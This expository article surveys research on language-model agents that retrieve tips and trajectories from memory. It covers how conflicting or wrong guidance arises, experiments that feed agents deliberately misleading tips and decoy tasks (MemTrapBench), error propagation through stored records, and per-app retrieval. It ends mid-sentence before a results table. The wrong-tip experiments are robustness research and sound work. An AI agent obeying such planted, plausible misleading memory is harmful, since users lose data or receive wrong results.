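# Conflicting retrieved guidance in language-model agents, and retrieval by app as a remedy

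## How agents use retrieved guidance, and how pieces of it come to conflict

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model operates software for a person. It reads the screen of a phone app or website, chooses an action such as tapping or typing, and repeats this until it finishes the task or gives up. Many agents use advice from earlier runs, in the form of short tips, worked examples, or full records of what an agent did. A retrieval program fetches some of this advice from a store and adds it to the prompt, the text the model reads before it acts. The advice often helps, but advice that was right in one app can be wrong in another, and two retrieved items can call for opposite actions on the same screen. Researchers have proposed keeping a separate store for each app, stating explicitly when each piece of advice applies, keeping only lessons general enough to apply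 everywhere, and having the agent judge advice before following it.

### The agent loop

A prompted agent is one that text in the prompt steers, with no retraining of the model. It works in a loop: observe, choose an action, observe the result. Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Experience*, a survey of memory in language-model agents, write one turn of the loop as

aₜ ~ π(aₜ | I, oₜ, mₜ), with mₜ = Retrieve(M, oₜ).

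Here oₜ is what the agent sees at step t, I is the fixed set of instructions, M is the whole store, and mₜ is the few items retrieved from it. The language model π assigns a probability to each possible action based on the text in its prompt, and the agent draws its action aₜ from those probabilities. Guidance is any text or example that someone gives the agent to steer its actions. It shifts the probabilities only by being in the prompt with the task and the screen, and a wrong item shifts them through the same mechanism as a right one.

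A turn can be a single click. In an example from *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023), a web page lists a button as element 1582 with the label "Add to Cart". The agent answers with the command to click 1582, the site updates, and the new page becomes the next observation. *WebArena* tests agents on 812 tasks on self-hosted websites, including a shop, a discussion forum and a code-hosting site. *AndroidWorld* (Rawles, Clinckemaillie and colleagues, 2024) sets 116 tasks in 20 real Android apps, where the agent gets a screenshot and a list of interface elements and can tap, swipe, type or go back. A third environment that recurs in this research is *ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020), a simulated household where an agent uses text commands to carry out six types of chore, such as heating an object and then putting it in its place.

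### From a finished run to a line in the prompt

A language model keeps nothing from one run to the next, so an agent that found the right menu yesterday has to find it again today unless it is given text that records the discovery. To make such text, the program first records the run as a trajectory, the sequence of observations and actions. A language model then distils one trajectory, or several together, into a shorter text, which the program stores. When a new task arrives, a retriever finds the stored items that best match it and inserts them in the prompt. Systems differ most in how they distil trajectories. In the survey by Luo and colleagues, some systems keep trajectories nearly whole, some correct and annotate single trajectories, and some extract rules from many trajectories at once.

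Retrievers often match texts by comparing their embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get lists pointing in similar directions. Cosine similarity, u·v / (|u||v|), measures how closely the directions of two lists u and v match. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The retriever embeds the new task, compares it with the stored items and returns the few with the highest scores. The score mostly reflects subject matter, so "save a note in app A" and "save a note in app B" will score very high against each other whether or not the two apps behave alike.

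*ExpeL* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2023), an early design now of historical interest, let an agent attempt a set of training tasks, with retries after failure, and kept every trajectory. GPT-4 then read pairs of failed and successful attempts at the same task, and batches of successes at different tasks. From these it edited a running list of lessons by adding, rewriting, upvoting or downvoting them. A new lesson started with a score of two, and a lesson whose score fell to zero was removed. At test time the agent received the entire list, whatever the task, along with a few successful trajectories from the tasks closest to the new one by inner product (the u·v in the cosine formula).

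The trajectories helped little unless they matched the task. On ALFWorld, the agent completed 59.0% of tasks with trajectories picked by task similarity and 42.5% with trajectories picked at random, while an agent with nothing from earlier runs completed 40.0%. The lessons were not matched to the task. The distilling prompt required every rule to be "GENERALLY APPLICABLE" and banned any mention of the trials behind it. Fu, Kim and colleagues (2024) later criticised this choice in *AutoGuide* because a guideline without its context can confuse the agent.

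That prompt also let GPT-4 vote a lesson down if it contradicted another lesson on the list. This is sensible when one of the two is wrong. But when each is right in its own setting, the vote removes a correct lesson, even though a few words on where each applies would have kept both.

*Mobile-Agent-E* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, January 2025) applied the idea to phone tasks that involve several apps. The agent attempted 25 tasks on a real phone, in five groups such as online shopping and travel planning. After each task, two language-model modules reviewed the record of actions and errors and updated a memory that was passed to the next task in the group. The memory held tips, which are general advice in plain language, and shortcuts, which are fixed, named sequences of operations. One shortcut taps a text box, types text and presses Enter.

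Every shortcut has a field for its precondition. The typing shortcut, for example, requires an empty text box on the screen, and the module that chooses actions has to check for one first. Tips have no such field, though some include a condition in their wording. Many would fit almost any phone task, such as the advice to "use a systematic approach" when going through menus or to "ensure smooth transitions between apps". Tips this general rarely conflict with other guidance, but they also rarely help the agent decide which button to press.

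The memory improved the agent's scores and contained 58 tips and 7 shortcuts after all 25 tasks. For a collection of that size, Wang and colleagues tried having a language model pick out the items relevant to a new task instead of inserting them all. Some of the tips would conflict if they lost a conditional clause. For example, a tip from the restaurant searches is to include specific details such as location and cuisine in the query, while a tip from the tasks on trending topics is to use broader search terms if specific ones find nothing.

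Even a written precondition can omit something the shortcut depends on. The shortcut for creating a note requires the Notes app to be open with its orange Add button in view, then taps the screen at fixed coordinates (929, 2053). Presumably the button was there on the Samsung phone that Wang and colleagues used for all their experiments. On a phone with a different screen, or after a redesign that moved the button, the tap would miss even though the precondition was met.

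### Two correct tips on one screen

Conflict can be defined exactly by treating a tip as a pair (C, a), where the condition C is the set of situations in which the tip is right and a is the action it recommends. A situation includes the app, the screen and the goal. Two actions are incompatible in a situation if at most one of them can be right there. Two tips conflict in a situation if both conditions include it and their actions are incompatible there.

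Two tips with accurate conditions cannot conflict, because both actions would be right in any situation that belonged to both C₁ and C₂, and incompatible actions cannot both be right. Conflicts can arise when distillation drops a tip's condition. The tip then appears to the agent to apply in a larger set of situations C′, in the extreme case all of them. C₁′ and C₂′ can overlap where C₁ and C₂ did not, and in the overlap the agent reads two incompatible recommendations, each correct in the situations it came from. *SkillFusion* (2026), a method for merging instruction files for agents, also defines conflict by scope, labeling two constraints a hard conflict when they are "logically contradictory under overlapping scope".

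Suppose that pressing Back saves the note in notes app A, but discards it in notes app B unless the user has first tapped a check mark. An agent completes one task in each app, and a language model writes a tip based on each run, without naming the app. The tip from app A is to press Back when the note is finished, because that saves it. The tip from app B is to tap the check mark when the note is finished and never to press Back before that.

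Both tips go into a pooled store, which mixes items from all apps. Later someone asks for a shopping list in app B. The request resembles the two earlier tasks about equally, so the retriever returns both tips. After the agent types the list, the screen shows a Back arrow and a check mark, and the agent's prompt contains one tip to press Back immediately and another not to. If the agent follows the tip from app A, it loses the list. The same pair would do less harm in app A, where an agent that followed the tip from app B would waste a few steps looking for a check mark that does not exist.

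The condition can be lost even when the lesson is written carefully. A run in app A contains no evidence that the app matters, since the app never varies within it. ExpeL compares a failure with a success at the same task, but if both attempts took place in the same app, the lesson will be about some other difference between them. Much of the shortening is also deliberate. Luo and colleagues describe the most abstract stored experience as rules "detached from any specific scenario", and count this as an advantage because such rules can carry over to unseen tasks. They also observe that knowledge in a changing environment is typically "conditional rather than eternally valid". Both observations seem right, but a distiller has to decide which parts of a scenario it can safely drop, often after seeing only one scenario.

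### How a single item can mislead

A single item can also mislead an agent without conflicting with another, and the remedy depends on how it misleads. Labeling a tip with the name of its app, for example, doesn't help if the tip was never true. The pair model separates the cases, and the invented notes apps provide an example of each.

| Problem | In terms of condition and action | In the notes apps |
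|---|---|---|
| Conflict between items | Two conditions, as the agent reads them, both cover the situation, and the actions are incompatible | Both tips about Back arrive together |
| Misapplied guidance | The situation lies outside the true condition, but the item looks as if it fits | Only the tip from app A arrives, and the agent is in app B |
| Irrelevant guidance | The action has no bearing on the goal | A tip on sorting search results arrives while the agent is writing a note |
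| Outdated guidance | The condition used to cover the situation and no longer does | An update to app A makes Back discard the note |
| False guidance | The action is right in no situation | A tip recommends saving by a double tap on the title, which never worked |

Researchers have documented real cases of most of these. Mobile-Agent-E wrote itself a shortcut for switching to another app and searching there, but the shortcut was wrong from the start because it left out the tap that enters the app. In another run, the agent called a search shortcut too early, before it had reached the app with the search bar, and the shortcut's written precondition did not prevent this. Fu and colleagues show a run in which lessons irrelevant to the current context led an agent to reason and act incorrectly.

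Outdated items are hard to handle because they still rank as relevant in a search by meaning, as Luo and colleagues point out. When an app's interface changes, which is called drift, the text of the tip stays the same, and so does its embedding. Guidance that an attacker plants is a separate security problem, and *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (Pandey, 2026) distinguishes it from conflicts between two legitimate sources.

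### Which of these problems experiments have tested

Most experiments on bad guidance in agents test misapplied guidance, even when researchers describe it as conflicting. In *The Compliance Trap*, Chen, Bai and Yuille (2026) study what they call conflicting memory. In each test, the agent gets one short passage of dos and don'ts that refers to real elements of the website and leads to a wrong result. Depending on the test, the agent sees the passage at the first step only, at every step, or only after it has taken a few actions. The passage conflicts with the task, and no second passage contradicts it. The design works well for measuring whether an agent resists plausible bad advice, but it cannot show how the agent would choose between two pieces of advice.

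Research on question answering has studied contradictions for longer. *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency* (2026) cites studies from 2021 onward in which the passages given to a model contradict one another or contradict what the model learned in training. Those results probably apply only partly to guidance for agents. When two passages give different dates for one event, a model can look for the better source. But two tips about a Back button can both be correct and come from excellent sources because they apply to different apps, so the agent has to work out which app it is in. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026) is closer to this situation. In 193 of its 541 test cases, stored memories about a user disagree because they belong to different contexts, though the memories concern matters such as restaurants and transport rather than operating an app.

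Tests with two contradictory sets of instructions are recent and few, and they use coding tasks, written documents or single commands rather than an app's screen. In October 2026, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2026) presented *One Skill Too Many* as the first empirical study of conflicts between harmless skills installed together. A skill is an instruction file that tells an agent how to do one kind of job. From 20,947 public code repositories, they estimate that nearly one in four installed skills sits beside another skill for the same job, which can happen without anyone choosing it. However, their coding agent at first sees only the skills' names and short descriptions, and it usually picks one, so the experiment mostly tests which file the agent opens and, to a lesser extent, what it does after reading both.

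In each of 52 scenarios, Pandey places a stored memory about the user and a skill file in the prompt. The two disagree on a single point, and a vague task follows them. In one scenario, the memory records that the user's deployments this quarter all went to an old server address, the skill file requires a new one, and the task is to start the deployment. In the pair model, this memory is an item whose condition was a period of time. Neither source counts as correct, so Pandey records which one the agent's action follows. Across three openly available models, which source the agent followed depended on the model, the type of disagreement and the order of the two texts.

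Razmara, Azizi and Aryashad (2026) found in *One Skill Takes Over* that when two skills contradict each other on one rule, models often drop unconnected rules too, which the pair model does not predict. They wrote 16 pairs of skills for the same job, such as writing the message that accompanies a code change. Each skill has six rules, of which one contradicts a rule in the other skill and three have no connection to the other skill. With one skill in the prompt, models followed 93 to 99% of its rules. With both, the share fell to 61 or 62% on all seven models, a much larger drop than one unavoidable contradiction explains. Depending on the model, 45 to 78% of outputs followed all three unconnected rules from one skill and none of the three from the other.

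The main cause was the worked example at the end of each file, which showed an output that followed only one skill. When Razmara and colleagues ended both files with the same example, which satisfied both skills, these takeovers fell to 1–15% of outputs on the six models they tested. Agents that operate apps often receive demonstrations and whole trajectories along with tips. If the effect extends to these agents, a trajectory from the wrong app could keep them from following good advice, even when the two do not conflict.

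## What conflicting guidance does to an agent's decisions

An agent with a wrong tip in its prompt may ignore it, follow it briefly and then recover, or follow it until the task fails. When Chen and colleagues gave agents wrong tips on web tasks, the agents followed about two in three and seldom recovered. But *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents often do just as well when nonsense replaces the lessons in their prompts, which suggests that they were hardly using the lessons. Both findings can be true, mainly because the two groups put very different kinds of text in the prompt.

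### Following one tip through a run

Chen and colleagues divide a tip's effect into three stages. At entry, the tip first changes an action. During propagation, that change spreads to later actions while the agent still sees the tip. In recovery, the agent returns to a correct path after the tip has led it off one.

To observe these stages, they had each model attempt a task once with no tip and then again with various tips. Every attempt began from the same state of the website, and the model always gave its most probable output, so nearly any difference between two runs of a task comes from the tip. Tips were helpful, wrong for the task, or unrelated. An unrelated tip was correct advice for another task on the same website, included to check whether extra text does harm by itself. Each tip appeared at the first step only (early), at every step (persistent), or from the third step on (late).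 Comparing early tips with no tip measures entry, and comparing persistent with early tips measures propagation. Late tips test whether an agent will drop a plan it has already begun.

One of the tasks was to add a product review in a web shop. The helpful tip was to open the product's page and write the review there. The wrong tip was to start from the "My Reviews" section of the account page and avoid the product page, on the false grounds that its review form "often fails to load". A tip written for another app may recommend the wrong route, but it will rarely include an invented reason to avoid the right one. Wrong tips like this one are therefore probably more misleading than most of what a retriever fetches by mistake.

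### How often agents complied, and what it cost

A second language model judged compliance from the agent's first action. The agent complied if that action plausibly carried out the tip's first recommendation, and did so more closely than the agent's first action without the tip. Chen and colleagues then averaged the loss of success over the tasks where the agent complied:

damage per compliance = (1/|C|) Σ (yᵢ⁰ − yᵢᶜ), summed over the tasks i in C.

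C is the set of tasks on which the agent complied, and |C| is the number of tasks in it. The value yᵢ⁰ is 1 if the agent completed task i without the tip and 0 if it failed, and yᵢᶜ is the same for the run with the wrong tip. For example, Qwen3.5-27B, an openly available model with 27 billion parameters, complied on 51 tasks. It completed 25 of them without the tip and 12 with it, so the damage is (25 − 12)/51, or 25.5 percentage points. Both counts cover the same 51 tasks, so the comparison is fair even if agents comply more often on easy tasks than on hard ones.

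The main experiment used 77 WebArena tasks and five models. With a persistent wrong tip, the results were:

| Model | Complied | Success without the tip, same tasks | Success after complying | Damage in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E4B | 63% | 23.4% | 21.3% | 2.1 (−10.6 to 14.9) |
| Gemma-4-26B | 63% | 38.1% | 30.9% | 7.1 (−4.8 to 19.1) |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 69% | 26.4% | 17.0% | 9.4 (−3.8 to 22.6) |
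| Gemini-3-Flash | 72% | 46.3% | 27.8% | 18.5 (3.7 to 33.3) |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 66% | 49.0% | 23.5% | 25.5 (11.8 to 39.2) |

All five models complied at similar rates, from 63 to 72%. Success after complying fell to between 17 and 31%. The damage ranged from 2.1 to 25.5 percentage points and was generally larger for models that did better without the tip. The samples are small. The damage to Gemma-4-E4B is one task out of 47, and only the intervals for Gemini-3-Flash and Qwen3.5-27B exclude zero.

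The 77 tasks are also not typical of WebArena, because Chen and colleagues kept only those on which an early tip, helpful or wrong, had changed the outcome for one of the two Qwen models. They acknowledge that this inflates the effects. The inflation is probably greatest for the Qwen models, which makes the 18.5 points lost by Gemini-3-Flash the more trustworthy figure. On 684 WebArena tasks, with tips that a language model had written from earlier runs, the average effects were far smaller. Qwen3.5-9B lost 1.9 points and Qwen3.5-27B gained 1.7. These averages combine good and bad tips, so they are a poor measure of the harm from a bad one, but they do show that a store of ordinary tips lowers scores by far less than 25 points, if at all.

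Over the whole subset, showing Qwen3.5-27B a wrong tip at every step lowered its score by 20.8 points, about 2.4 times the loss from showing it at the first step only. Wrong tips shown late in a run had a weak effect. A typical run took about seven steps, and the agent had usually settled on a route by the third.

Agents were more likely to adopt a wrong tip when they had no firm plan of their own. Chen and colleagues split the tasks by whether the model had committed to a strategy when left alone. In the four openly available models, agents adopted the wrong tip on 86% of tasks where the model had no committed strategy and 43% of tasks where it had one. The 43% figure is based on only 4 to 17 tasks per model, because the models had no strong preference on most tasks. Helpful tips changed the agents' behavior less often than wrong ones, partly because helpful tips often recommended what the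 agent would have done anyway.

### Tasks with a trap built in

Chen and colleagues built MemTrapBench, a set of 231 browser tasks, to avoid choosing tasks by their outcome. The tasks typically take 15 steps, and each has a verifiable goal and a tempting wrong route. Claude Opus 4.7 drafted the tasks and tips, and the researchers checked them by hand. In one task, the agent has to refund an order to a particular destination, which it should first select from a menu. The wrong tip is to click the prominent orange Refund button because the system will supposedly route the money automatically.

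| Model | Success without a tip | With a wrong tip | With a helpful tip | With an unrelated tip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10.8% | −9.5 | +25.5 | −2.6 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 12.1% | −10.8 | +29.9 | +0.9 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 22.5% | −21.2 | +30.7 | +1.3 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 32.9% | −26.0 | +29.4 | −1.7 |

The changes are in percentage points, and the tip was present at every step. Unrelated tips made almost no difference, so the length of the prompt cannot explain the losses. With wrong tips, each of the three openly available models had a success rate of 1.3%. They completed none of the tasks with a conspicuous decoy, such as the orange button.

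The gains from helpful tips, 25.5 to 30.7 points, look larger than interface advice would normally produce. In about a quarter of the tasks, the helpful tip contained a value the agent needed to finish. Those tasks account for half to two thirds of the total gain, depending on the model.

In MemTrapBench's tests of openly available models, the harm began when the agent reached the screen the wrong tip was about, rather than at the first step. Wrong tips changed the first action in fewer than 8% of runs, because they concerned a button that the agent would meet only later. The compliance rates of 63 to 72% come from the WebArena subset alone.

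Recovery looks different on the two sets of tasks, partly because of how it is measured. Chen and colleagues count an agent as recovered when its actions match those of its run without a tip. On WebArena, the Qwen models recovered in about 13% of the runs that a persistent wrong tip had diverted, and the Gemma models in about 32%. On MemTrapBench the rates were 45 to 61%, yet almost every run failed. Chen and colleagues attribute these failures to actions that the agent cannot undo, such as submitting a form with the wrong value. That is plausible, but these models also failed 78 to 89% of the MemTrapBench tasks without any tip, so an agent that recovered was, more often than not, returning to actions that failed the task.

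### Whether stronger models suffer more

Chen and colleagues conclude that wrong tips hurt stronger agents more. This is true in percentage points, but much of the difference is arithmetic, because if every model falls to about the same low level, the one that started highest falls furthest. On MemTrapBench, Gemini-3-Flash, the strongest of the four models, lost 79% of the success it had without a tip, slightly less than the 88 to 94% lost by the three openly available models. On the WebArena subset, the proportional loss rises with strength, from 9% for Gemma-4-E4B to 52% for Qwen3.5-27B, but that subset was built around the Qwen models' reactions.

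The similar compliance rates suggest only that being better at the tasks did not make a model better at rejecting a wrong tip. Model family also matters. Gemma-4-26B did better than Qwen3.5-9B without tips on the WebArena subset and still lost less with them. In a separate comparison on 611 WebArena tasks with tips retrieved from earlier runs, the 27-billion-parameter version of the older Gemma-3 lost 3.4 points, while Qwen3.5-27B gained 1.7. These models are all small or mid-sized, so the results may not carry over to the most capable ones.

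### Run length, position and rival tips

On MiniWoB++, a collection of web exercises that take two or three steps, persistent wrong tips barely changed success, with differences of −2.9 to +3.9 points. The same three models lost 4.5 to 20.8 points on the WebArena subset, where runs take about seven steps, and 9.5 to 21.2 points on MemTrapBench, where they take 15. Chen and colleagues infer that the damage develops only if a run is long enough. However, the three benchmarks differ in many ways besides length, and both Qwen models lost about the same at 15 steps as at seven.

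The position of a tip mattered only when the tip was helpful. Chen and colleagues moved the tips from the system prompt, the standing instructions at the top, to the end of each page description. The losses from wrong tips changed by at most half a point, but the gains from helpful tips shrank by 4 to 16 points, and for Qwen3.5-27B they halved. Moving guidance to a less prominent place would therefore reduce its benefit without protecting the agent from wrong tips.

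Another experiment is closer to retrieval from a pooled store, where several tips arrive together. On 32 tasks with decoys, the agent saw either the wrong tip for its task or that tip mixed with three wrong tips for similar tasks. Qwen3.5-27B completed 12.5% of the tasks with the single tip and 31.2% with all four, compared with 65.6% with no tips. Gemma-4-26B completed 18.8% with either one tip or four. The extra tips seem to have made it harder for Qwen to pick out the harmful one. The mix contained no correct tip, so the experiment cannot show whether an agent would choose a correct tip over wrong ones.

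In the same experiment, a language model rewrote the wrong tips to name buttons and labels that did not exist on the page. This raised success by an average of 29.7 points for Qwen3.5-27B and 23.4 points for Gemma-4-26B. Most of the harm from wrong tips occurred when the agent could follow them on the current page.

### How one error becomes many

In these experiments, the researchers wrote the wrong tips themselves, and each tip affected only the run in which it appeared. In a working system, an agent's own mistakes can enter the store and influence later tasks. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied agents that retrieve records of similar past tasks as examples. They found that when a retrieved record's task closely resembles the new one, the agent's output often closely resembles the output in the record, which they call experience-following.

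A retrieved record helps the agent when the record is right. When it is wrong, the agent tends to copy the mistake, and the program may then store the new output as another record. On the next similar task, the agent can retrieve two wrong examples instead of one. Xiong and colleagues call this error propagation.

They tested it on four agents. One predicted the values of a hidden linear function, an artificial task in which the size of every error is known. The others answered questions about health records by writing code, planned a car's path, and identified attacks in network traffic. Most runs used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. Every agent started with a store of correct examples, and the rule for adding new records varied. Ida (2026), in *最先端NLP勉強会2026*, slides for a Japanese reading group, gives the success rates from the published version:

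| Task | Add nothing | Add every run | Add runs that a trained judge approves | Add runs that match the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear function | 67.5% | 55.5% | 67.4% | 71.0% |
| Health records | 16.8% | 13.1% | 34.7% | 38.5% |
| Driving | 40.1% | 32.3% | 47.4% | 51.0% |
| Network attacks | 71.5% | 59.9% | 79.5% | 85.4% |

Adding every run made all four agents 4 to 12 points worse than adding nothing, while adding only verified runs made all four better. A deployed agent rarely has the correct answers to check against, so the judge's column is more realistic. Xiong and colleagues trained that judge, a language model, on 300 labeled examples. GPT-4o-mini without such training was a worse judge, and two of the four agents did worse with the runs it chose than with nothing added.

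To isolate the effect of stored errors, Xiong and colleagues compared each store with a copy in which every record held the correct output. When the rules for adding records were lax, the gap between the two widened as the agent did more tasks.

A record that passes the check can still mislead an agent. Xiong and colleagues looked at how agents did on the later tasks that used each record, and deleted records with poor results. Even in the stores of verified runs, this raised success by 0.8 to 4.2 points on the three realistic tasks, though success fell by about one point on the artificial one. Evidently, some records that were right for their own task were poor examples for tasks that looked similar, as with misapplied guidance. Ida objects that the experiments cannot separate the effects of bad records from those of bad retrieval, and that a better retriever might avoid some of the mismatches.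 None of the four agents operates an app, and each store covers one kind of task, so the results show how errors spread among similar tasks but not how far they would spread between apps.

### When agents seem to ignore their lessons

Zhao and colleagues tested whether agents use the guidance they are given by altering it. If an agent uses a piece of guidance, damaging it should change what the agent does. In four existing systems, including ExpeL, they emptied trajectories, shuffled their steps, or swapped them for trajectories from unrelated tasks. They also emptied condensed lessons, scattered error markers through them, or replaced them with irrelevant statements or strings of symbols.

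Damaging the trajectories greatly reduced success on tasks that require action. In G-Memory, a system in which several agents share a store, the model Qwen3-235B completed 78.4% of ALFWorld's household tasks. Replacing the human-written examples with irrelevant trajectories lowered this to 47.8%, while replacing the lessons with symbols lowered it only to 77.6%. The more capable GPT-5.2 also depended on trajectories in this system. Its success fell from 75.4% to 47.0% when Zhao and colleagues shuffled the steps of the trajectories that the agents had recorded themselves.

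To check whether the trajectories had drawn attention away from the lessons, Zhao and colleagues tested ReasoningBank, which stores only lessons, on WebArena. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, removing the lessons lowered success on all four groups of websites. But replacing them with irrelevant statements or symbols worked about as well as keeping them, and sometimes slightly better. They conclude that the lessons help through superficial features, such as the presence of a block of text. The evidence for that is not very strong. Each group has only 106 to 187 tasks, so a real difference of three or four points could easily go unnoticed. The error markers are also a weak test of whether an agent reads its lessons, because most of the advice around them is still readable in the published example.

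Zhao and colleagues also looked inside the models, using gradients to estimate how strongly each part of the prompt affected the output of several Qwen3 models running ExpeL. The condensed lessons had little influence at any layer, while the record of the current run had the most influence, especially in the later layers. Larger models completed more tasks but depended on the lessons no more than small ones did.

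### Why both findings can hold

Where the two groups ran similar tests, they got similar results. Chen and colleagues' unrelated tips resemble Zhao and colleagues' irrelevant lessons, and neither had much effect. Tips distilled automatically from earlier runs changed the Qwen models' success by less than two points on WebArena's 684 tasks, which fits the finding that condensed lessons do little.

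The disagreement is about plausible but wrong instructions, which none of Zhao and colleagues' alterations produced. An agent that reads "Literature contains various genres and styles" is right to carry on with its own plan, because the sentence gives it nothing to follow. But it can immediately act on a recommendation to click the orange button.

Zhao and colleagues' own failure cases support this reading. They examined ReasoningBank runs that failed with lessons and succeeded without them. In one, a user asked how much refund to expect for an order canceled in 2022. A stored lesson advised against opening an order's details if the total was already visible. The agent cited this lesson in its reasoning, did not open the details, and reported $2,126.32 from a different order. Without the lessons, it opened the right order and found the correct total of $365.42. So although the system seemed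 insensitive to its lessons, the agent did follow one that gave a concrete instruction for the screen it was viewing.

The effect of advice also depends on whether the model needs it. Many condensed lessons recommend things a capable model does anyway, such as refining a search that returns the wrong results. Removing such advice changes little, even if the agent read it and agreed. Chen and colleagues found that even their hand-written helpful tips recommended something new on only 34 to 41% of the WebArena tasks. Wrong tips nearly always recommend something new, so they have more chances to change what the agent does.

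Part of the difference comes from what the two groups measured. Zhao and colleagues mostly compared success rates, but an agent can follow a tip without its success rate changing. Gemma-4-E4B followed 63% of the wrong tips and failed one more task out of 47 as a result, so a reader who saw only its success rate would think it had ignored them.

The type of task explains less of the disagreement. Zhao and colleagues found that damaging either trajectories or lessons hardly mattered on questions that a model can answer largely from its training. But both groups also used WebArena, so the difference between answering factual questions and operating a website cannot explain all of it.

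Trajectories fit the same explanation, since they consist of specific actions, and the copying that Xiong and colleagues observed also involved complete examples. It is less clear how much harm a trajectory from the wrong task does. Zhao and colleagues report that empty trajectories lowered performance about as much as irrelevant ones, so much of the drop probably came from losing a good example rather than from following a bad one.

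A direct test would take a system such as ReasoningBank, replace some of its lessons with specific and plausible wrong ones, and record the agent's actions as well as its success. Neither group ran this test. If the explanation is right, agents will mostly ignore vague advice from the wrong app and follow specific advice that they can carry out. The tip to press Back in the invented notes apps is dangerous because both apps have a Back button, so an agent can follow the tip in the wrong app.

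## The case for keeping guidance separate for each app

With app-specific retrieval, the agent searches only the guidance collected for the app it is using. This is meant to keep the agent from seeing the tip to press Back in notes app B, where it could do harm. In *Mobile-Agent-RAG*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) argue for this approach on the grounds that planning a task and operating a screen need different kinds of guidance. Planning takes strategy, such as looking up a restaurant in a maps app, comparing reviews, and then writing a summary in a notes app. Operating a screen takes precise instructions for one app's interface, such as which button opens the reviews. Their agent therefore draws its plans from one shared store but has a separate store of screen-level records for each app, "to avoid cross-app interference".

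Whether a tap is right depends on what is at that spot on the screen, and a record from another app describes a different screen. At best, such a record matches what the agent would have done anyway, and otherwise it interferes. A search by meaning will not filter these records out.

In the pair model, distillation tends to drop a tip's condition, which includes the app. Keeping a separate store for each app restores that part of the condition, so tips from different apps can no longer appear in the same prompt. Tips from the same app still can, and they may conflict. For example, Back might save a note on the editing screen but close the app on the list of notes.

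Many apps share conventions, such as a magnifying glass for search, so a record from one shopping app might well help in another that has no records yet. The claim that other apps' records can only interfere is therefore too strong as a general rule. Zhou and colleagues do not measure how often other apps' records help or harm. The claim is most plausible for records as detailed as theirs, which include the coordinates of each tap.

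### A shared store for plans, separate stores for actions

Mobile-Agent-RAG keeps the structure of Mobile-Agent-E, in which one language model plays several roles under different prompts. The model plans as the Manager and acts on the screen as the Operator. Each role has its own search.

The Manager searches once, at the start of the task. Its store contains plans that involve any of the apps, each with a task description and the steps a person took. In one plan, for finding a hotpot restaurant near a university campus and noting its address and rating, the person opened Maps, typed the query, opened the first result, scrolled down, then opened Notes and wrote the answer. The program compares the new task with the stored task descriptions by cosine similarity and puts the three closest plans in the prompt. The Manager then writes its own plan and names the first subtask and the app for it.

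The Operator searches before each action. The program takes the app's name from the Manager, sets aside the stores of all other apps, and returns the single closest record from the one that remains:

record = argmax cos(f(q), f(tᵢ)), over the records i in K_app.

Here q is the current subtask, tᵢ is the subtask under which record i is filed, f computes the embedding, and K_app is the store for the named app. Each record consists of a subtask, a screenshot and the correct action for that screen, including details such as where to tap. The screenshot goes into the prompt beside the current screen, so that the model can compare the two and adjust the action, but it is not used in the search.

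The filter depends on the Manager naming the right app, and it does not guarantee a relevant record. The search has no minimum score, so it returns the closest record in the store even if none is close. Of the 167 records across all eight stores, Notes has only five and Maps has 28. The search uses only the wording of the subtask, so the Operator gets the same record until that wording changes, even if the screen has changed.

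To fill the stores, Zhou and colleagues had the agent carry out 25 tasks while a program logged each subtask, screenshot and action. A person stepped in when the agent went wrong, and annotators later corrected or deleted bad records. This took about five hours and cost an estimated $74 in model fees.

### Pooled and filtered search in the notes apps

The invented notes apps show what the filter changes. Suppose that the agent has just typed a shopping list in app B, and its current subtask is "save the shopping list". The store contains four records, with invented similarity scores:

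| Filed under | App | Action | Similarity to the current subtask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save the grocery list | A | Press Back | 0.91 |
| Save the meeting notes | B | Tap the check mark | 0.84 |
| Start a new note | B | Tap the plus sign | 0.60 |
| Sort notes by date | A | Open the menu | 0.45 |

A pooled search for the single best match returns the record from app A, and an agent that follows it loses the list. That record ranks first because a shopping list is more like a grocery list than like meeting notes, but that similarity has nothing to do with how either app saves. A search for the two best matches returns both conflicting records. A search restricted to app B returns the record about the check mark first and the one about the plus sign second. The plus sign record is irrelevant at this point, but it doesn't contradict the check mark record.

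Adding the app's name to the text of each record and to the query would raise the scores of the records from app B. That might be enough here, where the gap is 0.07. But the name is only a word or two of the embedded text, so adding it cannot rule out a wrong match the way a filter can.

A ranking can also count the app as one factor among several. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Learn to Test?*, specify such a ranking for an agent that tests phone apps:

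relevance = 0.4 × scope + 0.4 × similarity + 0.2 × recency.

Scope is 0.7 for an item tied to the current app and 0 for one tied to an incompatible setting. Recency is 1 for a new item and decays as exp(−days/30). If all the records are new, the check mark scores 0.82 and Back scores 0.56, so the right record ranks first. But if nobody has yet recorded how to save in app B, and the record about starting a note is 60 days old, that record scores 0.55 and Back ranks first again. Liu and colleagues warn that similarity and recency "can still favor an incompatible entry", and they require a further check against the current screen. Their experiments do not test the formula, because the software they examined ranks items differently.

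Some systems use one memory for all apps. *MobileRAG* (Loo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) stores each successful run under the user's request, whatever apps it involved. If a new request is similar enough to an old one, the agent receives the old steps as guidance, and if the two are identical, the program repeats the steps. A whole run includes the step that opens the app, so the later steps at least fit that app. But the repeated run could put a list in app A when the user wanted it in app B. MobileRAG also searches the web and installs missing apps, so comparing its scores with those of Mobile-Agent-RAG would provide little evidence about how to divide a memory.

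### Results with and without the retrieved records

Zhou and colleagues tested their agent on Mobile-Eval-RAG, a benchmark of 50 tasks that they wrote for the purpose. Each task involves two or three apps and takes about 17 steps on average. Half of the tasks supplied the stores and the other half served as the test. The strongest rival was Mobile-Agent-E with self-evolution, the version that writes its own tips and shortcuts. In each cell below, its result comes first and that of Mobile-Agent-RAG second:

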